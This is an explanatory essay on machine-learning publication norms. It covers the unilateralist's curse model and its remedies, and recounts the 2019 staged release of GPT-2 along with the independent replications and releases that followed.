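# Publication Norms in Machine Learning and the Problem of Unilateral Release

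## The argument for deciding release as a group

Publication norms in machine learning are shared expectations about what researchers and companies make public, when they do so, and who gets access. They cover papers, code, data and model weights, the numerical parameters that training produces and that a user needs to run the model. The field has long favoured openness. Researchers usually post their papers publicly as preprints, before or without peer review, and many developers publish open weights, which anyone can download. Openness lets outsiders check results and build on them, but it also gives the same material to people who want it for fraud, hacking or weapons, and a developer cannot recall a file that others have copied.

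Since 2019, when OpenAI at first held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, researchers, conferences and companies have tried several ways of handling work that might do harm. A recurring difficulty is that several groups can often make the same release. If nine laboratories decide that a model is too dangerous to publish, but a tenth disagrees and publishes it, the most optimistic laboratory has in effect decided for all ten.

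Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of an action to happen too often when any one of several well-meaning agents can take it on their own judgment. In their opening example, a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Publishing the discovery could help others develop defences, but it could also help someone build a weapon. Most of the group think publishing is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon spread.

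In one real case, Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England in 1859, partly for hunting. Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. In a case closer to scientific publishing, staff at the magazine *The Progressive* pieced together the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s and printed it. Probably four governments knew the secret at the time, and each had chosen to keep it. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the magazine was wrong to publish.

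### The model

In the formal version, each of N agents can take some action, such as releasing a model. The action has a true value V*, which is its contribution to the common good and is the same whoever acts. Nobody knows V*. Each agent forms an estimate equal to V* plus a random error, independent of the other agents' errors, and acts if the estimate is above zero.

Suppose that V* is negative, so that release would do more harm than good. An agent rightly holds back as long as their error is too small to lift the estimate above zero, which means an error below −V*. Let F be the cumulative distribution function of the errors: F(x) is the probability that an error falls below x. One agent then holds back with probability F(−V*). Independent probabilities multiply, so all N agents hold back with probability F(−V*)^N. The probability that at least one of them releases is

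P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

As the number of agents N grows, the probability P that at least one of them releases the work approaches 1. The only exception is when release would be so harmful that no agent could misjudge it badly enough to go ahead.

If V* = −1 and the errors follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one), then F(1) is about 0.84, so a single agent wrongly releases 16% of the time. Two agents acting separately produce a release 29% of the time, four about 50%, five 58% and ten 82%. If the five instead follow a majority vote, a release requires at least three to err at once, which happens about 3% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other ways of deciding, and for a good release of equal size.

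| How five agents decide | Harmful release goes ahead (V* = −1) | Good release fails to happen (V* = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may release | 58% | 0.01% |
| One member decides for all | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| The average of the five estimates decides | 1% | 1% |
| Any one may block | 0.01% | 58% |

One advantage of letting anyone release is that good releases almost always happen, because for one to be missed, all five would have to misjudge it. A field in which nearly every release is beneficial therefore loses little by leaving everyone free to release. The case for a collective rule gets stronger as harmful releases become more common or more damaging.

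The problem arises in the model even though the agents all want the same thing and their errors are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic. The average of many estimates tends to settle near the truth, but the highest estimate determines whether release happens, and it tends to rise as the group grows. With standard normal errors, the most optimistic of five agents overestimates by 1.2 on average, and the most optimistic of twenty by 1.9. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overrates an item is the one who buys it. Some later writers use the name more loosely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies it to a race between rivals who each hope to win, which is a problem of conflicting interests and needs different remedies.

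These figures depend heavily on the errors being independent. AI developers read the same papers, hire from the same places and often test for the same dangers, so their mistakes probably overlap. If five agents always made the same errors, they would all release or all hold back, and the chance of a harmful release would fall from 58% to 16%. The chance for a real group is presumably somewhere in between. Shared errors also make group decisions less useful, since a vote can't correct a mistake that all the voters have made.

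### Three remedies

Bostrom and colleagues conclude that agents in this position should follow a principle of conformity, which means acting alone less often, enough that the action is no longer taken too often overall. They describe three ways to do this.

Collective deliberation means that agents share evidence and reasons before anyone acts. In the model, five agents who average their estimates make the harmful release only about 1% of the time. This is better than even a vote, because voting does not capture how strongly each agent leans. Outside the model, communication takes time and money, and the agents may not know who else is in their position. Sometimes sharing the information is itself dangerous. For example, a scientist cannot safely circulate a dangerous recipe to ask others whether to publish it. People who have discussed all the same facts also often still disagree about whether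 a project is worth its risks. Especially because of this last problem, the paper does not rely on deliberation alone.

Under epistemic deference, each agent lowers their estimate because others with the same power have held back. The technique comes from auctions. A careful bidder knows that she will win only if everyone else valued the item less, so she works out what the item is probably worth assuming she has won, and lowers her bid accordingly. A laboratory can likewise ask what a release is worth assuming its own estimate is the highest.

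Bostrom and colleagues assume that V* and the errors each come from a standard normal distribution, and that every agent acts only on estimates above a common threshold. A lone agent should act on any estimate above zero. For two agents the best threshold is 0.54, and for four it is 1. At the best threshold, acting has an expected value of zero for an agent whose estimate equals the threshold while everyone else's falls below it. Each additional agent with an estimate below the threshold is further evidence that V* is low, so the best threshold rises with the number of agents.

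In the worked example, four agents who act on any positive estimate make the harmful release about half the time. With a threshold of 1, they make it about 9% of the time, but they also miss the equally large good release about 6% of the time, which they would otherwise almost never do. To set the right threshold, an agent has to know roughly how many others there are, how noisy their judgments are, and that they all follow the same rule. According to the paper, people will typically find this infeasible, partly because the value of a real decision seldom comes as a single number.

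Under moral deference, each agent keeps their own opinion but lets the group, or an appointed decider, choose the action. A deliberately silly example is a rule that the tallest agent able to act does so if they think it worthwhile, while everyone else does nothing. Among five agents, this cuts the chance of a harmful release from 58% to 16%. Height has no connection with judgment, but the rule removes the bias because the decider is no longer selected for optimism. It doesn't protect against the tallest person's own mistakes, and nobody would adopt it, so Bostrom and colleagues propose three more plausible norms.

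One option is to defer to existing laws and customs where the curse would lift if everyone did so. Their example is the screening procedure that a group of scientific journals adopted in 2003 for papers open to misuse. Such a norm is relatively easy to accept because it builds on institutions people already respect, but it fails across borders. If every laboratory obeys its national law and the laws differ, the most permissive country's law determines what can be released to everyone.

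Another norm is to call for a majority vote among those able to act, and to abide by the result. The vote in effect follows the median estimate, so one wildly optimistic member cannot swing it. A group can also decide by consensus, as American microbiologists did when they paused research on recombinant DNA in 1974. Under the remaining norm, agents who cannot communicate each imagine how such a vote would go, and act only if they expect a majority in favour. This works less well than a real vote because people tend to overestimate how far others agree with them. It still restrains the most optimistic agents, provided that they realise they are the optimists.

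The paper leaves open the difficult question of who should have a vote. Limiting the vote to those able to act would exclude others whom a release may affect, who could number in the millions. It may also favour optimists, since some people are unable to act only because they thought the project was a bad idea and never developed the means. For example, an organisation that considers the most capable AI models too dangerous to build would have no say in a vote among those who have built one. Outsiders, however, may be unable to judge a dangerous finding without first learning what it is.

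In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the argument, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) also raise the concern that conformity helps already powerful groups act together. They give the example of a cartel of mafia bosses, which society would prefer to see fall apart. A pact among a few large AI companies to withhold their models would invite a milder form of the same suspicion, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the companies were being cautious or protecting their market.

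### When one agent can block

The same mathematics applies when an action needs everyone's cooperation, so that any one agent can prevent it. The most pessimistic estimate then decides the outcome, and good actions fail too often. In the worked example, five agents who each hold a veto stop a beneficial release 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues point to treaties that every signatory must ratify and to the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes reflect national interest, but others may reflect honest disagreement about what the common good requires. The principle of conformity also applies here, so someone who alone objects to an action should hesitate to block it.

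A joint decision procedure is a vote, board or agreed rule whose result the participants accept even when they disagree with it. If a review board required unanimous approval before publication, the problem would change from too many releases to too few. One error may be worse than the other, so a board that feared an irreversible catastrophe might reasonably require more than a bare majority. It would then lose more of the benefits of publication, and each additional member given a veto would increase that loss.

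### Whether rational agents escape the curse

A formal reply to the argument is that sensible agents already allow for the problem. The essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* accepts the original calculation but points out that it covers only naive agents, who act directly on their own impressions. The essay adapts a result about juries. When a verdict must be unanimous, a juror's vote matters only if every other juror votes to convict. A strategic juror takes this into account and may vote to convict despite private doubts, reasoning that the others must have seen something. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that a unanimity rule can therefore produce many wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and that the risk of convicting an innocent defendant can even rise with the size of the jury.

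In the version for publication, n scientists must each decide whether to write a risky paper. Beforehand, the paper is as likely to be good for the world as bad. Each scientist receives a private impression that is correct with probability p, and all of them share the same goal. Suppose that everyone simply follows their impression, and that yours is favourable. If someone else writes the paper, your choice makes no difference. It matters only when all the others stay silent, and on this supposition their silence means that n − 1 people had unfavourable impressions. Your favourable one cancels one of theirs, which leaves n − 2 unfavourable impressions unanswered. The probability that the paper is good is then

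1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^(n − 2))

Suppose each scientist publishes whenever their own impression favors release. Your choice then matters only if all the others had unfavorable impressions and stayed silent. In that case, even if your own impression is favorable, the probability that release is good is below one half whenever there are three or more scientists and their impressions are more accurate than a coin toss. With five scientists whose impressions are right 75% of the time, it is under 4%. You should therefore stay silent, so rational agents cannot settle on the rule “follow your own impression”.

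Permanent silence is not stable either. If everyone stayed silent whatever they thought, their silence would carry no information, and a scientist with a favourable impression would have good reason to trust it and publish. In the stable outcome, scientists with an unfavourable impression stay silent, and those with a favourable one publish with some probability, about 15% for fifteen scientists whose impressions are 75% accurate. *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2012) proves more generally that when identical agents cannot communicate, the best strategy they can all share is also an equilibrium, so none of them could improve the outcome by departing from it alone.

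The reply corrects the common misreading that the curse is inevitable for groups of altruists. But it is a weak defence of leaving everyone free to decide, even on its own assumptions. Fifteen naive scientists would publish a harmful paper 99% of the time. Fifteen rational ones, using the probability above, would still publish it about 43% of the time and would fail to publish a good one about 18% of the time, an overall error rate of roughly 30%. A single member deciding for all fifteen would err only 25% of the time, and a majority vote would err less than 2% of the time. The essay likewise concludes that collaboration does far better than separate rational choice.

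People often fail to reason this way in experiments. In a voting experiment by Esponda and Vespa (2014), described in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, between 50% and 80% of subjects, depending on the feedback they received, failed to draw the right inference from the supposition that their vote was decisive. Experience and hints did not correct the mistake. Koch and Penczynski found that difficulty with the same step, reasoning from the supposition that one has won, is a major reason people overbid in auction experiments. But the essay also cites research in which firms bidding in federal auctions behaved much as the theory requires. Companies with money at stake and repeated practice may learn to allow for the winner's curse, but a laboratory deciding on an unprecedented release has had no such practice.

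More encouragingly, subjects in the voting experiment had much less trouble learning from actual events than from hypothetical ones. If that carries over to publication, a laboratory will learn more from a rival's public statement that it has withheld a model, and why, than from any instruction to imagine what rivals might think.

### Where the argument applies

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Stuart Armstrong (2016), who had worked on the mathematics at Oxford, accepts the argument but thinks existing institutions often contain the problem. Almost any country could afford to spray sulphates into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, yet he finds it very unlikely that a single city would start such a project against the world's objections. He expects long negotiations instead, which would bring the parties' information and estimates together.

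In other settings, society benefits from individual overconfidence. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later testing is designed to catch the dangers. Most entrepreneurs are wrong about their prospects, but a market economy benefits when they try. A preprint with a flawed method is similar, because later researchers can find the flaw.

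Armstrong names three areas in which such protection is missing. Tail risks, meaning very unlikely but extremely bad outcomes, occur too rarely for institutions to learn from them. His example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous, where scientists relied on review methods developed for ordinary experiments. In under-regulated areas, nobody checks the inventor's work for mistakes, as with leaded petrol in the 1920s. New technologies usually arrive before any rules for them, and a large technology company can release one to a vast number of people at once. He placed future AI in all three categories but explicitly excluded the AI of 2016.

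The exemption soon became outdated, at least for open weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes such releases as irreversible, since users can copy, modify and redistribute the files where the developer cannot see. More organisations can also now make a consequential release. When OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. At least three companies could therefore each make a similar release, and they had no joint procedure for deciding whether to do so.

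AI fits the model less neatly because the model treats the value of a release as fixed, whereas the value of withholding an AI model depends on what other people can already get. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares how fast different groups find a substitute. Well-funded attackers may steal the weights, train an imitation from a hosted model's answers, or use a foreign equivalent. Small organisations that defend their own systems often have none of these options. In an illustrative baseline, attackers need about 1.05 years on average to obtain a substitute and defenders about 1.43 years, so withholding leaves the attackers ahead. Opportunistic criminals, however, have few alternatives and would gain nearly the full capability from an open release, and no one can undo the copying. Commey finds that any of four policies, from controlled access to minimally restricted release,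 can be best depending on the numbers.

The two models are connected because substitutes come partly from other developers who face the same decision. If all of them hold back, a dangerous capability stays scarce and restraint does a lot of good. If one of them releases, the others' restraint may achieve little beyond denying their own users a useful tool. A developer that expects another to release therefore has a reason to release even if it judges the danger correctly, and its own caution gives it no assurance about what the others will do.

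### Four questions for any attempt at a norm

The unilateralist's curse and its remedies offer a way to judge any collective publication norm, whether it concerns a single model, a conference or an agreement among companies.

- Did the people able to release pool their information beforehand? This is collective deliberation, and it has to happen early enough to affect the decision. An explanation after release may help with the next case but does nothing for the one at hand.
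- Did anyone revise their own judgment because others had held back? This is epistemic deference. It is the hardest to observe from outside, since a developer may cite others’ caution for reasons of publicity, or change its mind on new evidence of its own.
- Did anyone give up the right to decide alone? This is moral deference. Consulting others does not meet the test if the developer remains free to ignore them. There has to be some possible result that it would dislike and would still obey.
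- Were all those able to release included? In the worked example, if four agents hold a binding vote and the fifth stays outside, the chance of the harmful release is about 17%, compared with 3% when all five take part.

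## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019, the AI laboratory OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but declined to publish most of it. The model had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and it could continue a short prompt for several fairly coherent paragraphs. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), called the decision an "experiment in responsible disclosure". OpenAI had no authority over other groups that could build a similar model, so the plan depended on those groups choosing to wait as well, including any that thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger.

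*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral dissertation at Oxford, reconstructs what happened from interviews with people on both sides. It draws on 42 interviews he conducted with members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021. The OpenAI employees spoke under pseudonyms and were looking back on their own decisions, so their account of their motives deserves a little caution.

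### What OpenAI held back, and why

OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes, measured by number of parameters, over about nine months. The larger versions generally produced more coherent text.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The scientific paper and some of the code |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four sizes, and a simple detector |
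| August | 774 million | A report on the first six months, and a template contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a stronger detector |

In February OpenAI said only that it was withholding the larger models and would discuss the strategy again in six months. In May it adopted the name "staged release" for publishing smaller or weaker versions of a model first and larger ones later, while watching for misuse.

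*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) is OpenAI's own report on the experiment. Solaiman and colleagues feared that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media. Delaying the larger models would let OpenAI learn from the smaller ones first and give other researchers time to work on defences. Meanwhile, four research organisations partnered with OpenAI to study GPT-2, looking at disinformation, extremism, bias and the detection of machine-written text.

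These fears had grown as staff played with the model. A senior employee told Shevlane that colleagues had urged him not to release it before the US midterm elections in November 2018. Around the turn of the year, the employee was generating fake stories about Brexit and was startled by how good they had become.

The same employee said that the decision was also symbolic: "What if we take a stance and do something different to the default?" He and his colleagues expected models to keep improving quickly. They thought that if the field did not begin to change its habits while the stakes were low, it would be unready in five years, when readiness might matter a great deal. OpenAI said in the announcement that it was not sure its decision was right for GPT-2 itself.

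In January 2019, Google researchers described a related system and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting potential applications. This added some urgency for OpenAI's staff, who concluded that others would soon publish such models in the usual way and wanted to frame the discussion first.

OpenAI made this first decision alone. Solaiman and colleagues later wrote that before the announcement they did not know whether other laboratories would build and publish similar systems, or how soon. One person who copied the model told Shevlane that the code OpenAI published in February was about 80% of what he needed. By November, Solaiman and colleagues accepted that withholding the largest version could no longer keep it from others, because OpenAI had already described it and motivated people could reproduce it.

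### The difficulty of identifying the risky advance

To delay releasing a dangerous capability, a laboratory first has to identify which of its results are dangerous and not already available elsewhere, which Shevlane calls the identification problem. He thinks GPT-2 was an unusually good candidate for staged release because the quality of its writing was new and other groups were only just becoming able to match it. Even so, many researchers could not see what set it apart from earlier models, since it had a similar design with more parameters, data and computing power. One researcher joked on Twitter that GPT-2 was now dangerous because it had improved on the previous best score on a set of Wikipedia articles by 0.8.

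The joke was fair about GPT-2's modest gain in predicting the next word. But such a gain can come with a large improvement in the text a model writes, and OpenAI had been worried about the text.

The way the field rewards work is part of the problem. Researchers build careers on short conference papers, and most of the credit for a paper goes to its first and last authors. If 50 people spent three years on one project, each would get a small share of the credit for a single paper. Advances therefore build up over many papers, and it is hard to tell which one made the research too dangerous. An employee of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil-society groups, told Shevlane that they had no good answer for when incremental research becomes too risky to publish.

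Any rule about withholding models is hard to apply when each new model is only slightly better than the best public one. Each developer can truthfully say that its release changes little, but a long series of such releases can change a great deal.

Focusing on a model's new capabilities also narrows the discussion of risk. OpenAI concentrated on the risks of generated text because GPT-2 was clearly better at producing it than earlier models such as Google's BERT. Language models can also help a government sort and search the messages of a whole population, but GPT-2 was at most marginally better than BERT at that kind of task. Withholding GPT-2 to prevent such surveillance would have made no clear difference, so this possibly serious danger received less attention.

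A laboratory that calls its own model dangerous can seem to be boasting, since a powerful new capability tends to attract admiration as well as alarm. OpenAI added to this suspicion by briefing journalists before most researchers could try the model. In February 2019, EFF, a digital-rights organisation, warned about the risks of hinting at dangers without backing them up. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, reported that many machine-learning researchers saw a deliberate bid for media attention, while people working on AI policy largely welcomed the attempt to develop norms, even if this model was not especially risky.

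### Groups that waited

In late May 2019 researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, introduced Grover, a model similar to GPT-2 but trained on news articles specifically to write fake ones. They also trained detectors to recognise its output. They released the smaller versions of Grover and held back the largest.

Rowan Zellers, the lead author, disagreed with OpenAI about the risk. He told Shevlane that the biggest danger was not releasing such models, because researchers had to study them to build defences. He thought his detectors were a good solution for the time being, and Shevlane had the impression that he would have been happy to publish everything. Zellers held back because an immediate release might "rub people the wrong way". He had talked to other language researchers who considered these models dangerous.

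That comes close to moral deference, though a wish to avoid offence was clearly part of it. The team was also loose in its restraint. It published the full training code, which OpenAI had not done, and Zellers sent the largest model to researchers who emailed him, after looking up their names on Google. Grover was also better than GPT-2 at writing fake news, so following OpenAI's release schedule for each model size did not keep the danger the same. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that nobody yet knew how to compare the potential for misuse of two models with different strengths.

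According to Shevlane, the Grover team did not contact OpenAI about its plans before publishing, although the two groups later discussed the findings. Zellers and his colleagues had built Grover partly because of OpenAI's caution. They had asked for access to GPT-2 and were offered only a restricted demonstration of one of the smaller versions.

Zellers also came closer than anyone else involved to proposing a joint decision procedure. In *Why We Released Grover*, Zellers (2019) imagined a repository where researchers would upload potentially dangerous models. Others could study the code of a smaller version, and reviewers could vote on whether to release the trained model to the public. He said the idea still had key problems to resolve. No group deciding whether to release a GPT-2-like model in 2019 held such a vote.

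Several companies waited too. Hugging Face, which was then developing a conversational AI product, announced in May that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, thought people were overemphasising the risk of fake news, but followed OpenAI "for now" out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the issue. The chip-maker NVIDIA trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 and published the code without the weights. Researchers at Facebook and Harvard also withheld a model of 1.4 billion parameters.

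The groups' reasons for holding back matter for epistemic deference, because restraint is evidence of danger only if it was motivated by concern about the danger. Someone at Hugging Face told Shevlane that the company waited because it had borrowed heavily from GPT-2 and a rival release would be unfair, and because it expected OpenAI to publish soon anyway. An OpenAI employee thought that NVIDIA was avoiding bad publicity. AI21 had said outright that it doubted the danger. An outsider who counted each group's restraint as an independent judgment against release would have overestimated how worried the groups were.

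### Connor Leahy's reversal

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, spent about 200 hours building what he believed was a copy of the largest GPT-2 model. He had admired OpenAI, but he thought it was withholding the model out of corporate greed. He described himself as a "curious hacker", and told Shevlane that putting something off limits makes it more enticing. On 6 June 2019, Leahy published a long essay saying he would release his model unless someone changed his mind.

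Leahy emailed OpenAI at the same time, and by the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark, who led its policy team, and a couple of the researchers behind GPT-2. Clark went through the possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI had published, with examples such as the Russian disinformation campaign during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy told Shevlane that this partly changed his beliefs about the harm a release might do, but he left the call still inclined to publish. This collective deliberation left both sides better informed but still in disagreement.

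He then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that studies how to build superintelligent AI safely and that Leahy greatly admired. Shlegeris sided with Leahy against OpenAI on one point, as he did not think releasing this model would do much direct harm. He was worried about far more powerful systems in the future. Developers will need time to make those systems safe, and they are less likely to take it if their field expects everyone to publish at once. He saw OpenAI's delay as an early step towards a better norm, worth supporting even if GPT-2 was fairly harmless.

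Leahy was persuaded immediately. He thought there was a small chance the affair would become a case study in how the field sets its norms, and he did not want to be famous as the first person to defect. He told Shevlane that the existing norm was "publish everything or we will make fun of you", and he felt he had been part of the problem. On 13 June, a week after his first essay, he announced that he would keep the model private.

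By then he had also learned that his copy was poor. In an *Addendum* to the announcement, he gave its scores on three tests of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. His model scored 44 against GPT-2's 19 on Wikipedia articles, 109 against 9 on LAMBADA, and 202 against 37 on another standard collection. He doubted that it was as dangerous for generating text as even the smallest version of GPT-2, which was already public, though someone might use it as a starting point for training a better model.

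The poor scores make his choice harder to interpret. He gave up less than he had expected, since few people would have wanted the model. But the scores also removed most of the safety case for withholding it, so the argument for publishing this model, considered alone, was stronger than before. He still held it back, partly because publishing would undermine the message of his announcement.

Leahy's decision is a rare case of moral deference. The evidence about misuse had not convinced him, but he deferred to another laboratory's caution. One could object that he never really deferred, because he came to believe that breaking a norm is itself harmful, weighed that harm with the other considerations, and acted on his own judgment as before. That seems partly right. But the norm he wanted to protect was one of respecting other people's safety concerns, and he followed it in a case where he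 did not fully share the concern. He made no promise about future cases, though, and no group had voted on the question. He was following one company's policy because two conversations had persuaded him that it was worth supporting.

It would be hard to persuade a whole field this way. Leahy had announced his plan, asked publicly for counterarguments, and received personal attention from people he respected. If someone publishes without warning, nobody has the chance to object beforehand.

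### OpenGPT-2 and CTRL

When OpenAI released the third version on 20 August, it listed as its first lesson that coordination was "difficult, but possible". It had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had published a full-size model. Two days later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, computer science students at Brown University, published one. Their model was generally a little weaker than OpenAI's largest and better than the one OpenAI had just released.

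In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued that the delay could work only if the model was hard to copy, and two master's students with no experience of language modelling had just copied it. They also cited the Grover team's finding that large models help detect machine-written text, and argued that publishing one would therefore help defenders. They had built their program by making small changes to Grover's code, so the Grover team's partial release had shortened their work.

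Gokaslan and Cohen originally wanted to study GPT-2 but were not given access. They emailed its authors several times with technical questions and got no reply. According to Shevlane, they did not discuss their release plan with OpenAI's policy team.

Gokaslan and Cohen reasoned that many people could copy the model, so one more copy would do little harm. This is the opposite of epistemic deference, which might have led them to ask why none of the groups that already had copies had published one. The answer would have given them only weak grounds for caution, because several of those groups had held back for reasons unrelated to danger. But anyone able to release the model can make Gokaslan and Cohen's argument, and if they all accept it, the least cautious of them decides for the rest.

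In September a team at the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. CTRL let users choose a style for the text, such as that of a Reddit forum about conspiracy theories. Researchers who thought OpenAI too cautious had often argued that GPT-2 would be of little use to propagandists because it was hard to steer, and CTRL weakened that argument. Salesforce asked users not to use CTRL to promote violence, hate or environmental destruction, but acknowledged that the request was not legally binding.

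Salesforce, unlike Gokaslan and Cohen, sought outside advice on whether to release. It spoke to staff at the Partnership on AI, who had been drafting questions for researchers to ask themselves before publishing. For one question, researchers had to imagine that they regretted the decision a year later and explain what had gone wrong. Salesforce's researchers worked through the questions with the company's ethics team and sent the Partnership a summary of their conclusions. When Shevlane asked to see the answers, Salesforce said they were confidential. The Partnership's staff had signed non-disclosure agreements. They made no recommendation for or against release because they did not see that as their role.

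None of the Partnership's member organisations took part in this review, but the Salesforce researchers' paper presented it as an alternative to self-governance that drew on values from across society. The Partnership's staff were concerned enough about the draft to ask Salesforce to make clear that it had consulted only them. Solaiman and colleagues list CTRL among the first trials of the Partnership's process. The trial may have been useful as structured reflection, but Salesforce had not agreed to any outcome that could have stopped the release. Salesforce also did not contact OpenAI's policy team.

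Some of the Salesforce researchers made a more general argument in a companion paper. They pointed out that training a large language model cost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, while adapting one to a new task could cost about $3. They concluded that a model's effects depend mostly on the many people who later adapt it, so control should not be concentrated in the laboratory that trained it. An OpenAI employee drew the opposite conclusion when talking to Shevlane. Because training is expensive and everything afterwards is cheap, the employee argued, the laboratory holds the one point of control and gives it up when it publishes the weights. The second conclusion seems stronger, because having many later users makes a model harder to control after release, which is a reason to take more care beforehand.

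Once these models were public, other groups had less reason to wait. The Grover team published its largest version in September, noting that several other large models were already available. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November. It said it had kept to its schedule despite larger public models to give the community a complete test case. It also said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far, and cited survey results in which readers rated the credibility of the largest model's text at 6.91 out of 10, barely above 6.72 for the version released in August. The senior employee admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

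### Google's free computing

Grover, Leahy's model, OpenGPT-2 and CTRL all ran on Google's cloud computers. Leahy had joined the TensorFlow Research Cloud, which gives researchers free computing, without saying how he planned to use it. The machines proved too small for a model of GPT-2's size, and he had basically given up when Google's team wrote to ask for feedback. He mentioned GPT-2, and the team offered him a far more powerful cluster of its specialised chips. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he reported training on it for around a week. He told Shevlane that the computing was worth around $43,000.

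Gokaslan and Cohen received about $500,000 worth of computing time from the same programme. They trained ten versions, and the first was the best. Gokaslan said that Google's team was happy to help but asked them to release the model quietly, because Leahy's essay had drawn too much attention. Google had a commercial reason to donate computing time. Its chips compete with NVIDIA's, and code written for one kind takes work to move to the other. Papers that used large models on Google's hardware advertised it and encouraged later researchers to pay for it. Gokaslan and Cohen said in their post that the gift did not mean Google endorsed their views.

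Google did not publish any of these models, but it increased the number of people who could publish them, and a norm that applied only to those who publish would not cover Google. In January 2020 the company's own researchers withheld the weights of a large chatbot while they worked on its safety and bias, but the part of the company that sold computing evidently did not show the same restraint.

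Free computing probably did more to speed up the copies than to make them possible. Gokaslan thought that anyone willing to wait more than a month could have trained one model for under $10,000. Prices then fell much further. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) put the cost of training a model of the same class at around $20. OpenAI could therefore have hoped only to delay the copies.

### Why the field could not hold the line

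Shevlane judges the staged release a partial success. He estimates that about four to seven months passed before a malicious person could have downloaded a model similar to the full GPT-2. OpenAI was not fully prepared to use that time. In April 2019 one of its policy staff warned a colleague that they had nowhere near enough research to make good decisions about the later releases.

He doubts that agreed delays suit a large scientific field. At one leading machine-learning conference in 2020, the accepted papers came from nearly 500 organisations, and more than half had only academic authors. Universities have little power to stop their researchers from publishing. Most of the methods needed to copy a new model are already in the literature, because each advance is small. Researchers also need to publish, and a controversial model makes a good subject for a paper. OpenAI's warning prompted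 the Grover team to study fake news by building a generator.

GPT-2 was also easy to replicate because it took relatively little computing power to train. Its successor, GPT-3, took over 100 times as much, and others took much longer to replicate it.

Companies found it easier than universities did to withhold their work. A large company can review papers before publication and order its researchers to hold something back, and it employs policy staff and lawyers who worry about harm and bad publicity. Google, Microsoft and Facebook each quietly withheld some models in 2019 and 2020. Shevlane attributes this to the risks, although he could not interview the researchers involved. But a company can use the same authority to approve a release, as Salesforce did.

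A later attempt at staged release failed for a different reason. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened. Anyone with access to the files can in effect release the model, whatever the developers have agreed among themselves.

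OpenAI's defenders could reply that the staged release was meant mainly to set an example, rather than to gain a few months' delay. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) quoted Clark as saying that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating its own. In the same article, Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, thought that the staged release had achieved little because the model was so easy to copy, but that it might be useful as a precedent. The release gave other developers a method to imitate but did not produce an agreed rule about when to use it, and CSET concluded that the field had settled on no firm norms in 2019.

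In August, OpenAI wrote that it was unclear whom to approach at other organisations about unreleased models, and what the proper process was. Such discussions also required talking candidly about proprietary systems. Solaiman and colleagues added that they had largely been unable to find out how far other groups had got with their copies of GPT-2. They urged laboratories to experiment with ways of talking to one another before publication. OpenAI had been working with the Partnership on AI since June on guidance for the whole field.

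## The Partnership on AI's publication guidance

The Partnership on AI was well placed to host an agreement about releases, because rival developers already worked together there. In *Prioritizing Safety and Responsibility* (2023), it counted more than 100 partners from industry, universities, non-profit groups and the media. People at Google, DeepMind, Facebook, Microsoft and OpenAI commented on its publication guidance or helped to write it. But these companies were free to ignore the guidance.

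### From a dinner to public consultations

The project grew out of a dinner that the Partnership and OpenAI hosted in early March 2019, a few weeks after the GPT-2 announcement. As Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley (2019) recount in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, the guests acted as the review panel of an imaginary technology company. They had to decide whether to publish a hypothetical advance that someone might misuse, such as a system that generates realistic video or one that finds security flaws in software.

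The discussion soon turned to the limits of what one company's panel can do. Other laboratories might be making similar progress, so refusing to publish might delay the technology by only a few months or years. A panel would therefore do better to ask which defences people could build in that time. Several guests also worried that news leaks could force a decision before the company was ready.

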